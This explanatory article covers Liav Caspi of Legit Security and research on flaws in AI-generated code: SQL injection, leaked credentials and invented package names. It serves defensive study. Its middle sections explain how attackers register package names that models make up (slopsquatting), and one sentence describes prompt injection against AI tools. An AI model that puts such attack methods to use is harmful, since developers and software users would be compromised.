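# Liav Caspi on the security risks of code written by AI assistants

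## Who Liav Caspi is and what he has said about AI-written code

Liav Caspi is a co-founder and the chief technology officer of Legit Security, a company that sells tools for securing software development. He writes and speaks about the risks of AI coding assistants, such as GitHub Copilot, which use a language model to suggest or write code for a developer. He argues that the code often contains flaws an attacker can exploit and that the tools can expose passwords and other credentials. He therefore thinks security work has to move to the point when the tool produces the code. He came to this position gradually. In 2023 he published a long set of predictions about software security that did not mention AI assistants, and by August 2026 he was saying that agents wrote nearly all the code at his own workplace.

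Caspi began his career in Unit 8200 of the Israeli military, where, according to SANS, a security training organisation, he worked as an engineer, team lead and project manager. At Argus Cyber Security he built security into software for cars. He then joined a start-up that Checkmarx, a maker of code-scanning tools, later bought. At Checkmarx he led the architecture and product management of its first cloud-hosted product for open-source security. Caspi told CIO Influence, a trade site for technology executives, that Legit grew out of the frustration of those years, when security tools lagged behind the way companies built software and teams spent too much time working out what to fix. He founded Legit with Roni Fuchs, the chief executive, and Lior Barak, the chief operating officer. Caspi's job covers strategy, research and product management, according to SC Media's *Liav Caspi* profile.

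Legit sells products for the problems Caspi describes. SiliconANGLE's *Legit Security launches MCP Server to secure AI-generated code* (2025) reports that the venture-backed company last raised $40 million in September 2023. Most of what Caspi has said about AI-written code appeared in Legit's press releases, on its blog, or in webcasts it hosted or sponsored. He usually promotes a product alongside his warnings, though the warnings may still be right.

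### From suggestion to release

Much of Caspi's argument is about when a security check should happen, so this example follows one change to a program from start to finish. Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an AI assistant for a page that lists a customer's past orders, and the assistant proposes twenty lines of code. Those lines may rely on a dependency, which is software by other people, usually an open-source package, that the program needs to run. The code also has to reach the shop's database, which requires a secret, meaning a credential such as a password, access token or API key.

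If the suggestion looks right, the developer submits it to the team's shared code repository as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read and question before anyone merges it. Automated checks run at about the same point. Static analysis (SAST) inspects the source code for flaws without running it. Dependency scanning, also called software composition analysis (SCA), checks the program's packages for known vulnerabilities and licence problems. Build systems then assemble the program, and an automated pipeline tests it and puts it on live servers. The outside code, tools, build systems and services that go into the program make up its software supply chain.

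A coding agent handles more of this route by editing files, running commands and calling other services itself. It often calls those services through an MCP server, a connector that follows the Model Context Protocol standard and gives an AI tool access to data or other tools. Companies try to contain both assistants and agents with guardrails, which are rules or technical controls that limit what a developer or agent can do. For example, a company may require a human to review all generated code.

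Large companies run several scanners, each of which produces a long list of findings. Application security posture management (ASPM), for years Legit's main product category, is software that gathers those findings and ranks them by risk. Engineers picture the stages of development as running from left to right, so they call moving a check to an earlier stage "shifting left". Caspi's later position is that the check should happen before a pull request exists, which is about as far left as it can go.

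### The 2023 posts and who wrote them

Caspi's starting point appears in Legit Security's *2023 Predictions for Modern Application Security*, where he worried about open-source packages. Nearly all software contains hundreds of outside components, he wrote, and attackers keep trying to slip hidden code into them or publish malicious packages under names that resemble popular ones. He also worried about the systems used to build software. Legit kept finding build servers that fast-moving teams had set up and left unsecured, with source code and passwords on them. Caspi attributed most such problems to honest mistakes or gaps in knowledge. He also complained that developers faced too many alerts. An average container image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, could trigger hundreds of vulnerability warnings before anyone had changed a line of code.

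Caspi repeats all of these worries in his later statements, where he connects them to AI. His 2023 post does not mention AI assistants. The post is dated July 3, 2023, but he probably wrote most of it earlier, because he forecasts what 2023 will bring and then adds a note about a Gartner report from that May.

His company had already addressed the subject in "Securing AI-Generated Code", a post on Legit's blog that makes the fullest early case against Copilot from anyone at the firm. Nadav Noy wrote the post, though it is easy to mistake for Caspi's because Caspi later gave a webinar under the same title. Legit Security's *Nadav Noy* page lists it under May 30, 2023, and Security Boulevard, a security news site, groups it with Noy's other articles. It does not appear on Legit Security's *Liav Caspi* page. That absence is weak evidence, since an older copy of the page includes a May 2023 post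 that is no longer listed, but Noy's byline confirms that he wrote it. Caspi may well have agreed with all of the post's arguments, but Noy and the company made them.

Noy first noted that assistants learn from vast amounts of unverified public code, including its flaws, and cited a study in which nearly 40% of Copilot's output was vulnerable. Noy also feared that an assistant might include one company's leaked credential in a suggestion to someone else. GitHub had tried to prevent this, but Noy thought its filter could miss some types of secret. The post, as Legit Security published it, ends by promoting features that show which repositories Copilot users can reach and when someone installs an AI coding assistant.

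Noy also raised licensing, a risk that Caspi has mentioned only in passing. Open-source code is free to reuse, but with conditions. Some licences require only credit to the author, while others require a company to publish its own source code if it builds on the work. An assistant can reproduce such code without its licence notice, so the developer who accepts it may never learn of the conditions. Noy cited Tim Davis, who complained in October 2022 that Copilot had emitted large chunks of his copyrighted matrix code without attribution, even with the setting that blocks public code switched on. The next month, Matthew Butterick and the Joseph Saveri law firm filed a class action against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. Noy warned that companies using Copilot could also be liable if it turned out to break copyright law or licence terms. The post goes too far in describing suggestions in general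 as "lifted" from public software, since Davis's case is evidence that copying happens but little evidence of how often.

Caspi's writing on licences addresses an easier problem. In Legit Security's *Legit License Scanning and Policy Enforcement*, from February 2026, he warned that every package a team adds comes with a licence, and that most organisations discover a conflict only after release, when fixing it is expensive. A scanner can usually read the licence a package declares. But a fragment copied into generated code has no declared licence, so a scanner that reads only those would miss the kind of copying Davis complained about.

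### From models to assistants to agents

Caspi's first quoted remarks on AI in development are mild. Legit Security (2024) announced in February that its platform could detect where developers used AI. The company warned in the release that generated code might contain unknown vulnerabilities or infringe copyright, but it did not attribute the warning to a named person. The release quoted Caspi as saying that AI had huge potential, that companies should understand whether using it introduced risk, and that some customers had learned from Legit where their own developers were using it. Trade coverage of the launch did not quote him directly but paraphrased him as saying that security teams should be able to see who used the tools and for what kind of code, and that Legit hoped one day to recognise machine-written code by a change in a developer's usual style. The reporter, not Caspi, gave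 the explanation that models pick up flaws from public code.

That August, Caspi announced that Legit had joined the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry forum that Google founded. His post on the Legit Security blog treats AI mainly as a component that developers build into their products. He worried about malicious models on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing them, and about bugs in models that could allow supply chain attacks. He cited an IBM survey in which only 24% of new AI projects had a security component. He mentioned code generation as a trend, citing a Gartner forecast that it would figure in 80% of the product development lifecycle by 2025, but did not connect it to any particular danger. His view of AI as another outside component to vet is consistent with his earlier work running an open-source security product. In a release the same day, Legit Security quoted him saying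 that AI innovation was moving faster than security could handle.

In April 2025, almost two years after Noy's post, Legit Security (2025) quoted Caspi saying directly that code written with AI "is often susceptible to exploitable vulnerabilities, bugs, and security risks", the statement that best sums up his case. He added that organisations' grasp of the code they were creating had "dropped dramatically". He gave no figure or source for either statement. A day earlier, he had published Legit Security's *Announcing New Legit ASPM AI Capabilities*, in which he argued that AI coding had become so common that security teams would need AI of their own to keep up.

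Caspi's shift in attention from models to assistants closely followed Legit's products. In the April DevOps.com report *Legit Security Extends AI Reach of ASPM Platform* (2025), he talked about AI agents that would suggest fixes when a developer opened a pull request. By the end of June, Legit had an MCP server that let assistants such as Copilot and Cursor check the security of code inside the developer's editor, and Caspi told SiliconANGLE that it made secure coding "100 times easier". The wording of his warnings also changed slightly. In April he said security "has taken a backseat", but in July, in another release from Legit Security (2025), he said security and compliance "may take a backseat" as the volume of AI-written code grew.

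His interview with CIO Influence is undated, but he discusses the MCP server in it, so it came after that June launch. He said that everyday use of assistants like Copilot "opens the door to subtle yet critical issues in quality, legal, and security". He also told chief information officers that AI was their next supply chain and deserved the same rigour. His advice still mostly treated models as components. He recommended judging how trustworthy a provider is, finding out where the organisation uses AI, setting usage policies early, and asking how a model was trained and what data it touches. Citing Google, he said that AI wrote 50% of the company's code, whereas his April post had put the figure at 25%.

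Caspi was also still defending conventional scanners in August 2025. In CIO Influence's *Legit Security Launches AI-Native SCA and SAST Capabilities*, he called dependency scanning and static analysis critical for AI-generated code, but complained that many such tools lacked context and produced so much noise that developers refused to use them. Eight months later, Legit Security quoted him saying that "the old world of application security has no chance of keeping pace" with AI. The two remarks are consistent if he meant scanning after the fact, at human speed, though he did not say so. Legit sells both the scanners and the newer product that the second remark promoted.

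That product is VibeGuard, which monitors coding agents and applies guardrails as they work. Legit Security (2025) launched it in November 2025, promising to secure code "at the moment of creation". The executive quoted at the launch was Fuchs, so the slogan is better attributed to the company than to Caspi.

Caspi also discussed the subject in three undated webcasts. In Legit Security's *AI-Generated Code and the Next Era of Secure Development*, he spoke about how to adopt code assistants and "engineering agents" safely. He and the product manager Avishag Yulevich presented Legit Security's *Securing AI-Generated Code*, which shares its title with Noy's post. Its premise is that older security tools were designed for code written by humans, whereas prompts, context and outside services shape generated code, often outside existing controls. The third was a conversation with Mike Shema for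 SC Media, which Legit sponsored and whose notes misspell Caspi's first name as "Lev". Its topics include the security of the agents themselves and prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI tool reads. A late segment is about why AI security will improve.

By August 2026 agents were his main subject. When Legit Security (2026) released VibeGuard 2.0, Caspi said that security for agents has to operate on the developer's own machine. Two days later he explained his reasoning in Legit Security's *Secure Fast, Not Slow*, his most detailed statement on the subject and the one that draws most on first-hand experience. He wrote that Legit's engineers now spend most of the day directing agents such as Claude Code or Cursor, and that the company sees dozens of pull requests an hour. He reported near misses, including an agent that deleted code "by mistake", and described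 what Legit had learned from testing VibeGuard on its own staff. *Secure Fast, Not Slow* is a company's account of its own product, and it gives no count of the near misses.

In the post, Caspi also raised a worry he had not put so plainly before. He wrote that Legit used to trust its code partly because it tested it, and partly because trained developers had written it with care and other people had read it. With agents writing almost all the code, the second reason no longer applied. Legit instead had to hope that whoever directed the agent had used it safely, and it had no way to tell.

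## How coding assistants come to write insecure code

Caspi warned in April 2025 that AI-written code is often exploitable, and later described the problems to CIO Influence as "subtle yet critical". Flaws in working code are often subtle because they appear only when someone supplies an input the programmer did not anticipate, and database queries are the standard example.

### A query that works and can be attacked

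Take the online shop's order-history page, and suppose it looks up orders by email address. An assistant might suggest these two lines of Python:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

The first line joins the visitor's address to the text of a database command, and the second sends the result to the database. For `ana@example.com` the page shows Ana's orders, as it should. But suppose a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` instead of an address. The first quotation mark ends the address early, and the database receives this command:

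```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'
```

Since '1' always equals '1', every row meets the condition and the database returns every customer's orders. This attack is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language the command is written in. Attackers can also use it to change or delete records. Even an honest customer could cause an error, since the apostrophe in an address like `o'brien@example.com` would end the text too early.

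The safe version is no longer:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = %s", (email,))
```

Here `%s` marks where the address goes in the command. The program passes the address separately, and the database library treats all of it as data, so the attacker's input matches nobody's email. Programmers call this a parameterised query. For ordinary addresses the two versions return the same rows, so both pass a test that only checks whether Ana's orders appear.

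The parameterised version can still be insecure. If the address comes from a form, any visitor can type in Ana's and read her orders. The page should use the logged-in user's address, but nothing in the query shows that. The programmer has to know who will use the page, what each person may see and who might try to get around the rules. Security engineers call this a threat model, and a short request to an assistant rarely includes one.

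### Why a model suggests the unsafe version

A language model continues a text in whatever way its training makes most likely. Copilot's original model was trained on public code from GitHub, both good and bad. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that the most likely code is not necessarily the best. The study found that Copilot often used MD5 to protect stored passwords, a scrambling method that programmers once considered safe but attackers can now defeat. Old projects still use MD5, so the model had plenty of examples to copy.

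Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, gives a similar explanation in its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). It argues that public repositories contain thousands of queries that join strings and far fewer parameterised ones, especially in older code. It also suspects that models do worst in Java because there is so much old Java code. But Veracode did not measure the training data, and Pearce and colleagues knew of no study of code quality across all of GitHub. Veracode's SQL results also fit poorly with this explanation, because models avoided SQL injection on 82% of the tasks that tested for it. If unsafe queries were the most common and models simply copied the most common pattern, they should have done much worse.

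There is better evidence that models copy the code immediately around them. Pearce and colleagues asked Copilot to finish a Python function that removes an email address from a subscription database. With their basic prompt, 6 of 25 suggestions were open to SQL injection. They then added a second database function to the same file. When that function was safe, none of Copilot's 18 suggestions was vulnerable, and when it was unsafe, 17 of 18 were. The experiment tested the prompt, not the training data, but it suggests that an assistant will tend to write insecure code for a company whose old code is insecure. Smaller changes had less predictable effects. Replacing "remove" with "delete" in a comment made the top suggestion vulnerable, though with 25 samples per prompt some of this could be chance.

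Training may also fail to reward secure code. Veracode argues that AI companies judge their models mainly on whether the code compiles, passes tests and pleases users. Both versions of the shop's query would do well on those criteria, so the model gets no signal to prefer the safe one. The argument is plausible, but Veracode bases it on market incentives and gives no evidence of how any company trains its models.

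Coding agents can also write insecure code because they lack a threat model. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an agent missing a danger even though it could read the whole codebase. The researchers asked agents to build features in real projects, including a password check for Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. Checking a password takes a measurable time, so Django's secure version does a fake check when an account has no usable password, which makes every login attempt take about as long. The agent's version returned immediately in that case. It correctly rejected the login, but an attacker who timed the responses could work out which usernames existed and then target those people with phishing or stolen passwords. The flaw is subtle, though "critical" would be a strong word for it.

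### What the 40% figure measures

Legit Security's *Reality Check on Securing AI-Generated Code* surveyed 117 security leaders. Of these, 73% named new vulnerabilities as a top concern about AI-led development, and 56% named a lack of visibility or control over the code. The survey measured concern, so its figures don't show how common such flaws are.

The other number, nearly 40%, appears in Noy's 2023 post for Legit Security. Noy does not name the study behind it, but the figure matches the one from Pearce and colleagues, who tested a preview version of Copilot in 2021. They wrote 89 unfinished programs and asked Copilot for up to 25 ways to complete each one. They checked the resulting 1,689 valid programs with CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, or by hand, and found that about 40% were vulnerable.

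The researchers designed each of the 89 scenarios so that a simple, working answer could contain a particular flaw. Most targeted weaknesses on a list of the 25 most dangerous, compiled by MITRE, an organisation that catalogues software flaws. In those scenarios, 44% of the programs were vulnerable (50% of those in C and 38% of those in Python). The rate was 37% for variations on the SQL prompt and 28% for hardware designs. The overall figure is an average across all these scenarios, so a different selection would have changed it.

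The study therefore measured how often Copilot wrote insecure code on tasks with a known security risk. Much everyday code, such as a function that formats a date, carries no risk of SQL injection. To estimate the rate for ordinary code, one would also need to know how often ordinary tasks carry such a risk. If, hypothetically, one task in ten did, and Copilot failed 40% of those, then 4% of its output would have a flaw of this kind. The study gives no real figure for the share of risky tasks. Pearce and colleagues called their scenarios artificial, a caveat that Noy's sentence leaves out.

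A test with ordinary exercises gave a very different result. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of Copilot's answers to HumanEval, a set of exercises that tests whether code works, in which certain weaknesses appeared about 2% of the time. That is probably too low an estimate for a web shop's code, since short exercises seldom involve passwords or customer databases.

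In some ways the 40% figure is also too low. Pearce and colleagues checked each program only for the flaw its scenario targeted, although many had other flaws. They counted incomplete code as safe unless it was definitely vulnerable. They did not check whether the programs worked.

In *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023) studied code closer to everyday use. They collected 733 snippets from public GitHub projects, using descriptions and comments to identify code from Copilot or two similar tools. They then checked the snippets for every kind of weakness their scanners could detect, and found weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python snippets and 24.2% of the JavaScript ones. One of the most common was the use of predictable random numbers, which may be harmless in a game but dangerous in a password-reset link.

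This is better evidence of what reached real projects than the 40% figure, because the developers had kept the code. But developers who label their AI-written code may not be typical, and scanners sometimes raise false alarms. Both studies also cover early tools that mostly completed a line or a function, so their numbers are out of date.

### Newer models and agents

The most widely publicised recent figures come from Veracode's test of 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four kinds of flaw. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment that does not mention security, and Veracode's own scanner inspects the result. Veracode reported in *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (July 2026) that models had produced secure code 56% of the time on average. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reached 68%, and the worst of the eleven in the latest round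 reached 50%. Veracode has a commercial interest in these results, and the same release recommends its products for fixing flaws and blocking bad packages.

Veracode's headline figure, that nearly half of AI-generated code fails security tests, has the same problem as Noy's 40%, because every task offers a chance to write a flaw. The average also depends heavily on which flaws Veracode chose to test. According to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models passed 83% of the SQL injection tasks and 87% of the cryptography tasks. They passed only 15% of the tasks on cross-site scripting, where a page displays one visitor's text in a way that lets it run as code in another visitor's browser. They passed 12% of those on log injection, where an attacker's input can forge entries in a program's records.

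Veracode attributes the low scores to models' difficulty in tracing where data came from and whether an earlier step made it safe. The scoring method may also contribute. Pearce and colleagues tested a much weaker model and found cross-site scripting in only 19% of the programs they checked for it, but they counted code as safe if a function it called might have cleaned up the visitor's text. The two sets of tasks also differ, so the scoring may explain only part of the gap.

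Veracode's claim that security has stalled is also less certain than it sounds. The 56% is an average across more than 100 models tested since the programme began, so it would move slowly even if the newest models were much better. It must also cover a different set of models from the breakdowns in Veracode's release, because coding models average 51% there and general-purpose ones 52%, and no mix of the two could average 56%. The top scores do offer some support for the claim. In spring Veracode reported 70–72% for the GPT-5 models that reason at length before answering, slightly above GPT-5.5's score in July.

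Veracode tested models on single functions, without the tools an agent would have. Academic benchmarks now use larger tasks and also test whether the program works, because a program that does nothing is easy to secure. *BaxBench* (2025) gave models 392 tasks that involved building the server side of web applications, then tried to break into the programs.

Zhao and colleagues built a harder benchmark, SusVibes. It has 186 feature requests from real Python projects that average more than 200,000 lines of code. A human developer originally wrote each feature with a vulnerability that someone later fixed. The agent has to write the feature again without being told about the flaw. One set of tests checks that the feature works, and another checks for the old vulnerability. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in the SWE-Agent framework, produced working code for 57% of the tasks but code that was both working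 and secure for only 11.8%, even though the prompt included a general reminder to consider security.

Endor Labs, another security vendor, has since run newer agents on a 200-task version. The table shows some results from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Agent and model | Tested in 2026 | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
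|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | April | 62.6% | 22.4% | 36% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |

Newer models do better on this test. The best combination, Cursor with GPT-5.5, produced secure, working code about three times as often as SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4. Some of that gain came from solving more tasks, but the secure share of the working code also doubled. But between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6, Claude Code became much better at writing features that worked, while the secure share barely changed. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, reports a later Endor Labs result from June, in which Claude Fable 5 wrote working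 code for 59.8% of the tasks and secure, working code for 19.0%.

These percentages are not directly comparable with those from Zhao and colleagues, because SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 11.8% on their version and 7.8% on Endor's. They also don't represent rates for ordinary code, because every task comes from a place where a developer had already introduced a vulnerability. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that better coding models will soon write secure code without extra help. Even the best agent in the table left the known vulnerability, or another one the tests could catch, in about seven in ten of the features it got working.

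### Comparisons with human programmers

People write vulnerable code too, so none of these rates shows that AI makes software less secure. The most direct comparison of code written with and without AI is a randomised trial by Sandoval and colleagues, which three of the researchers behind the 40% figure helped to run. The team gave students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which memory errors are common and often serious. Some had a Copilot-like assistant and the rest did not. Fifty-eight students produced code that the researchers could analyse.

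The assisted students made critical security errors at a rate no more than 10% above that of the others. In the assisted group, 63% of the bugs came from code the students had written themselves and 36% from suggestions they had accepted. That split does not show which code was safer, because that also depends on how much of each there was. The trial is a useful corrective to the 40% figure because it measured the code people submitted after accepting, editing or rejecting suggestions. But the abstract's conclusion that assistants introduce no new security risks is too broad to rest on one small assignment. Of the 105 people who signed up, 47 never produced code for analysis, and the assistant used a 2022 model that could not carry out a whole task by itself.

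Fu and colleagues describe a comparison by Asare and colleagues, who found that Copilot was less prone than human developers to introducing vulnerabilities, though the results varied by type of vulnerability. So the early evidence gives little support to the idea that assistants were much worse than people. But if the rates are similar, a team that uses AI to write twice as much code will end up with about twice as many flaws.

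Today's agents are harder to compare with human developers. The developers' own first attempts would score zero on security in SusVibes, because Zhao and colleagues included a task only if the original human version worked but failed the security tests. The agents' low scores therefore don't prove that they do worse than people. *SecureVibeBench*, a set of 105 tasks in C and C++, is designed to make the comparison fairer. Each task reconstructs the point at which a real vulnerability entered a project, so that the agent starts from a similar position to the developer who introduced it. *SecureVibeBench* reports that current agents struggle to write code that is both correct and secure. But these tasks also come from human mistakes, and they leave out the times when a developer faced a similar risk and wrote secure code.

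## Exposed secrets and unsafe or invented dependencies

Caspi and Legit have both warned that AI assistants can expose credentials. A model can write a credential into source code or repeat one from its training data, and a developer can paste one into an AI session. Anyone who has a leaked database password can use it, whereas an attacker who finds an SQL injection flaw still has to work out how to exploit it.

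### How secrets get out

The shop's order-history page needs a password to connect to the database. An assistant might suggest this:

```python
db = connect(host="db.shop.example", password="plum-sparrow-42")
```

Programmers call this hardcoding. The assistant usually doesn't know the real password, so it either makes one up for the developer to replace or copies the real one from another file in the project. Either way, the real password can end up in the code. When the developer commits the file, meaning saves the change to the repository, everyone who can read the repository can read the password. Deleting the line later doesn't help, because the repository keeps earlier versions. A safer line takes the password from a setting outside the code:

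```python
db = connect(host="db.shop.example", password=os.environ["DB_PASSWORD"])
```

According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), popular guides for MCP servers, including some official ones, show developers how to put keys directly into a configuration file. Some developers then publish that file with their project. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked.

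In the 2023 post for Legit Security, Noy worried that an assistant might repeat a leaked credential to someone else. A model can learn a credential from public code only if someone has already published it, so the owner was at risk before the assistant repeated it. But old credentials often still work. GitGuardian retested a set that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still did in January 2026. *AppSec in the Age of AI*, a Legit Security white paper with no named author, raises the possibility that a model trained on a company's private code could also reveal secrets that were never public. Neither the post nor the white paper gives an actual case or a rate for such leaks.

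In an August 2026 post for Legit Security, Caspi called sharing credentials with AI tools "one of the most common pitfalls in agentic development". Suppose a developer wants an agent to query a test database and pastes in the password. Caspi explained that the password is then saved in history files on the developer's disk and becomes part of the agent's memory. The agent or an unvetted third-party plugin may use it later. He acknowledged that the best models increasingly refuse to accept credentials, but thought there were still plenty of ways to leak one by accident. He gave no figures, and the post promotes a Legit tool that passes secrets to agents without leaving them in those files.

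bdtechtalks gives his concern some outside support in *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*. According to the article, typing a key into a command used to be fairly safe because people rarely publish their command history, but coding agents can leave sensitive records in project folders that developers do publish. Someone at Legit Security later checked all 154,420 extensions in the marketplace for VS Code, a popular code editor, and found that almost 1 in 100 included Claude Code's local settings file. This shows how often people publish an agent's files by mistake, but a settings file need not contain a secret, so the number of leaked credentials could be much smaller.

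The assistants can have security flaws of their own. According to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories*, Legit's researchers found a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat that could expose private data, and GitHub has since fixed it.

### Do AI-assisted commits leak more secrets?

GitGuardian's report is the source of the claim that AI-assisted commits leak secrets 3.2% of the time, against 1.5% for others. The 3.2% covers only commits that name Claude Code as a co-author. The 1.5% is the average for all 1.94 billion public GitHub commits in 2025, including those made with AI. Claude Code's commits were only 0.4% of the total, so excluding them would barely change the average. A bigger problem for the comparison is that many other commits were probably made with an AI assistant but don't name it.

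GitGuardian describes both figures as the share of commits that contain a secret, but they look more like the number of secrets per 100 commits. It found 28.65 million new secrets in those 1.94 billion commits, or 1.5 per 100. One commit can contain several secrets, so the share of commits with a leak could be lower.

The monthly figures also fit poorly with the 3.2%. Claude Code's leak rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, or 3.1%. A yearly average can't be higher than the worst month, so either GitGuardian counted something differently in the two calculations or one of the numbers is wrong. By December the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for human commits. The claim that AI-assisted commits leak twice as often therefore describes only part of 2025 and was already out of date when GitGuardian published it.

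Even at the peak, the comparison doesn't show that Claude Code caused the extra leaks. From April, its commits contained about twice as many lines as the average, so twice as many secrets per commit would mean the same rate per line. People who used Claude Code in early 2025 may also have been less experienced, or may have been building AI products that need more API keys. A human usually decided to commit the code and may have typed the secret in. GitGuardian warned on its blog against reading the gap "as a simple tool failure".

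The later fall is just as hard to interpret. GitGuardian links it to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, but the rate had already started falling after August. The mix of users was also changing quickly, as labelled commits grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December. A randomised trial like the one Sandoval and colleagues ran on code flaws would be a much better test, because it would compare similar people doing the same task with and without an assistant.

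Across public GitHub, the number of new secrets rose by 34% in 2025 while commits rose by 43%. Secrets per commit therefore fell by about 6% in a year when AI coding spread rapidly. This suggests that much of the growth in leaks came from the growth in code. It doesn't show that assistants are safe, since GitHub blocks some common types of credential before they become public.

None of these figures measures the leak that Caspi described in August. A scan of public commits can't find a password held in an agent's memory on someone's laptop. It also provides little information about private code, where hardcoded secrets are more common. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones, but did not separate those figures by AI use.

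### Old and vulnerable packages

When Caspi told CIO Influence that "AI is your next supply chain", he mainly meant that companies depend on AI, though he also said that attackers could target AI code generators. Assistants also affect the ordinary supply chain, because they choose which packages go into a program. Legit's white paper warns about this choice, listing outdated, vulnerable and malicious libraries among the risks that AI tools have created, but it doesn't report how often the tools introduce such libraries.

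Outdated packages are a predictable result of how models are trained. Suppose most of the code in a model's training data uses version 2.1 of some package. After the data is collected, a researcher finds a serious flaw in 2.1, and the maintainers fix it in 2.2. The training data contains many uses of 2.1 but neither 2.2 nor the warning, so the model may well suggest installing 2.1. If it names the package without a version, the installer will normally fetch the newest one, which avoids the flaw unless the maintainers abandoned the package before fixing it.

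Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, in *Insecure by design?*, also warn that assistants may recommend outdated or vulnerable libraries, and that developers who trust the answer may not notice. Their paper is a review and contains no new measurements. A dependency scanner can look up a known flaw in a known version, but it has much less information to use when the model has invented the package.

### How a model invents a package

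Caspi doesn't appear to have publicly discussed invented packages, usually called hallucinated packages. He did not mention them in the CIO Influence interview. The descriptions of his webcasts for Legit Security don't list them, and the published topics of his conversation with SC Media mention supply chain risks only in general terms. He may have discussed them in one of the recordings, but there is no basis for attributing a view to him.

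Models invent package names through the same process that produces insecure queries. They predict likely text, and package names follow patterns that are easy to imitate. In an example from *Slopsquatting meets Dependency Confusion* (Nesbitt, 2025), a developer asks for Python code to read YAML, a common format for settings files. The model might import `yaml_parser`, a plausible name that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. The usual package is called PyYAML but is imported as `yaml`, and mismatches like this give a model more ways to get a name wrong.

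If nobody has registered the invented name, the installation fails and the developer loses a few minutes. But anyone can register an unclaimed name on PyPI or npm, the equivalent registry for JavaScript. An attacker can question a model, note which packages in its answers don't exist, and publish malicious code under one of those names. The next developer who gets the same answer will install the attacker's package without an error. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security documented this attack in 2023. It got the name "slopsquatting" in April 2025, from a conversation between Nesbitt and Seth Larson.

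A malicious package can also steal secrets, because installing it can run code on the developer's machine. In the Shai-Hulud 2 attack, criminals tampered with real npm packages to make them search for credentials during installation. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 affected machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. The attack did not depend on invented names, but a package with an invented name could do the same.

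### How often it happens

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, ran the first large study of the problem. They tested 16 models on Python and 14 of those on JavaScript, giving each model 19,200 prompts per language, and collected 576,000 code samples. Half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. A language model wrote the other half from the descriptions of popular packages.

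The name in an import line can differ from the package's name, so it is hard to tell from a piece of code which packages it needs. The researchers therefore collected any installation commands in the answers, then asked each model which packages its code required and which ones the original task would require. They checked the names against lists of all packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

The models generated 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445, or 19.7%, referred to packages that did not exist. This is a share of package names, not of code samples, and many of the names came from the follow-up questions and may never have appeared in the code. The overall figure also depends heavily on the choice of models, because 13 of the 16 were open models, which anyone could download. Their rate of nonexistent packages was 21.7%, compared with 5.2% for the three commercial models, all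 from OpenAI.

All 16 models also invented more Python packages when the prompts were about questions or packages that had become popular in the past year. So a model whose training data doesn't cover a new package may recommend an old one or make one up.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names were invented, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of the answers contained at least one invented name. The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial ones. Churilov concluded that the newest models were roughly level with the best of 2024. The comparison is loose because Churilov took names from the code and installation commands, whereas Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models to list packages. The prompts had also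 been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates, of 4.6% to 6.1%, because they counted some correct import lines as inventions when the import name differed from the package name, as it does with PyYAML. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. A different counting error, including modules that come with Python and need no installation, would have raised that figure to 32.3%. Some of the eight models were very small, and one with about 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half of the names it gave. A developer who runs a small model on a laptop may therefore face a much higher rate than someone using one of Churilov's five models.

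Researchers also disagree about what counts as an invented package. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) includes any package first registered after the model's training data ended, since the model could not have learned about it. This stricter definition catches names that attackers have already registered, which a check against today's registry would miss.

### The risk over many suggestions

A rate of 2% or 3% may sound low, but developers ask for a lot of code. If each answer has a probability *p* of containing an invented package, and the answers are independent, the chance that none of *n* answers contains one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one is therefore:

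1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table applies this formula to the lowest and highest rates per answer that Churilov found.

| Answers | Chance of at least one invented package at 2.2% | Chance at 3.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% |
| 10 | 20% | 29% |
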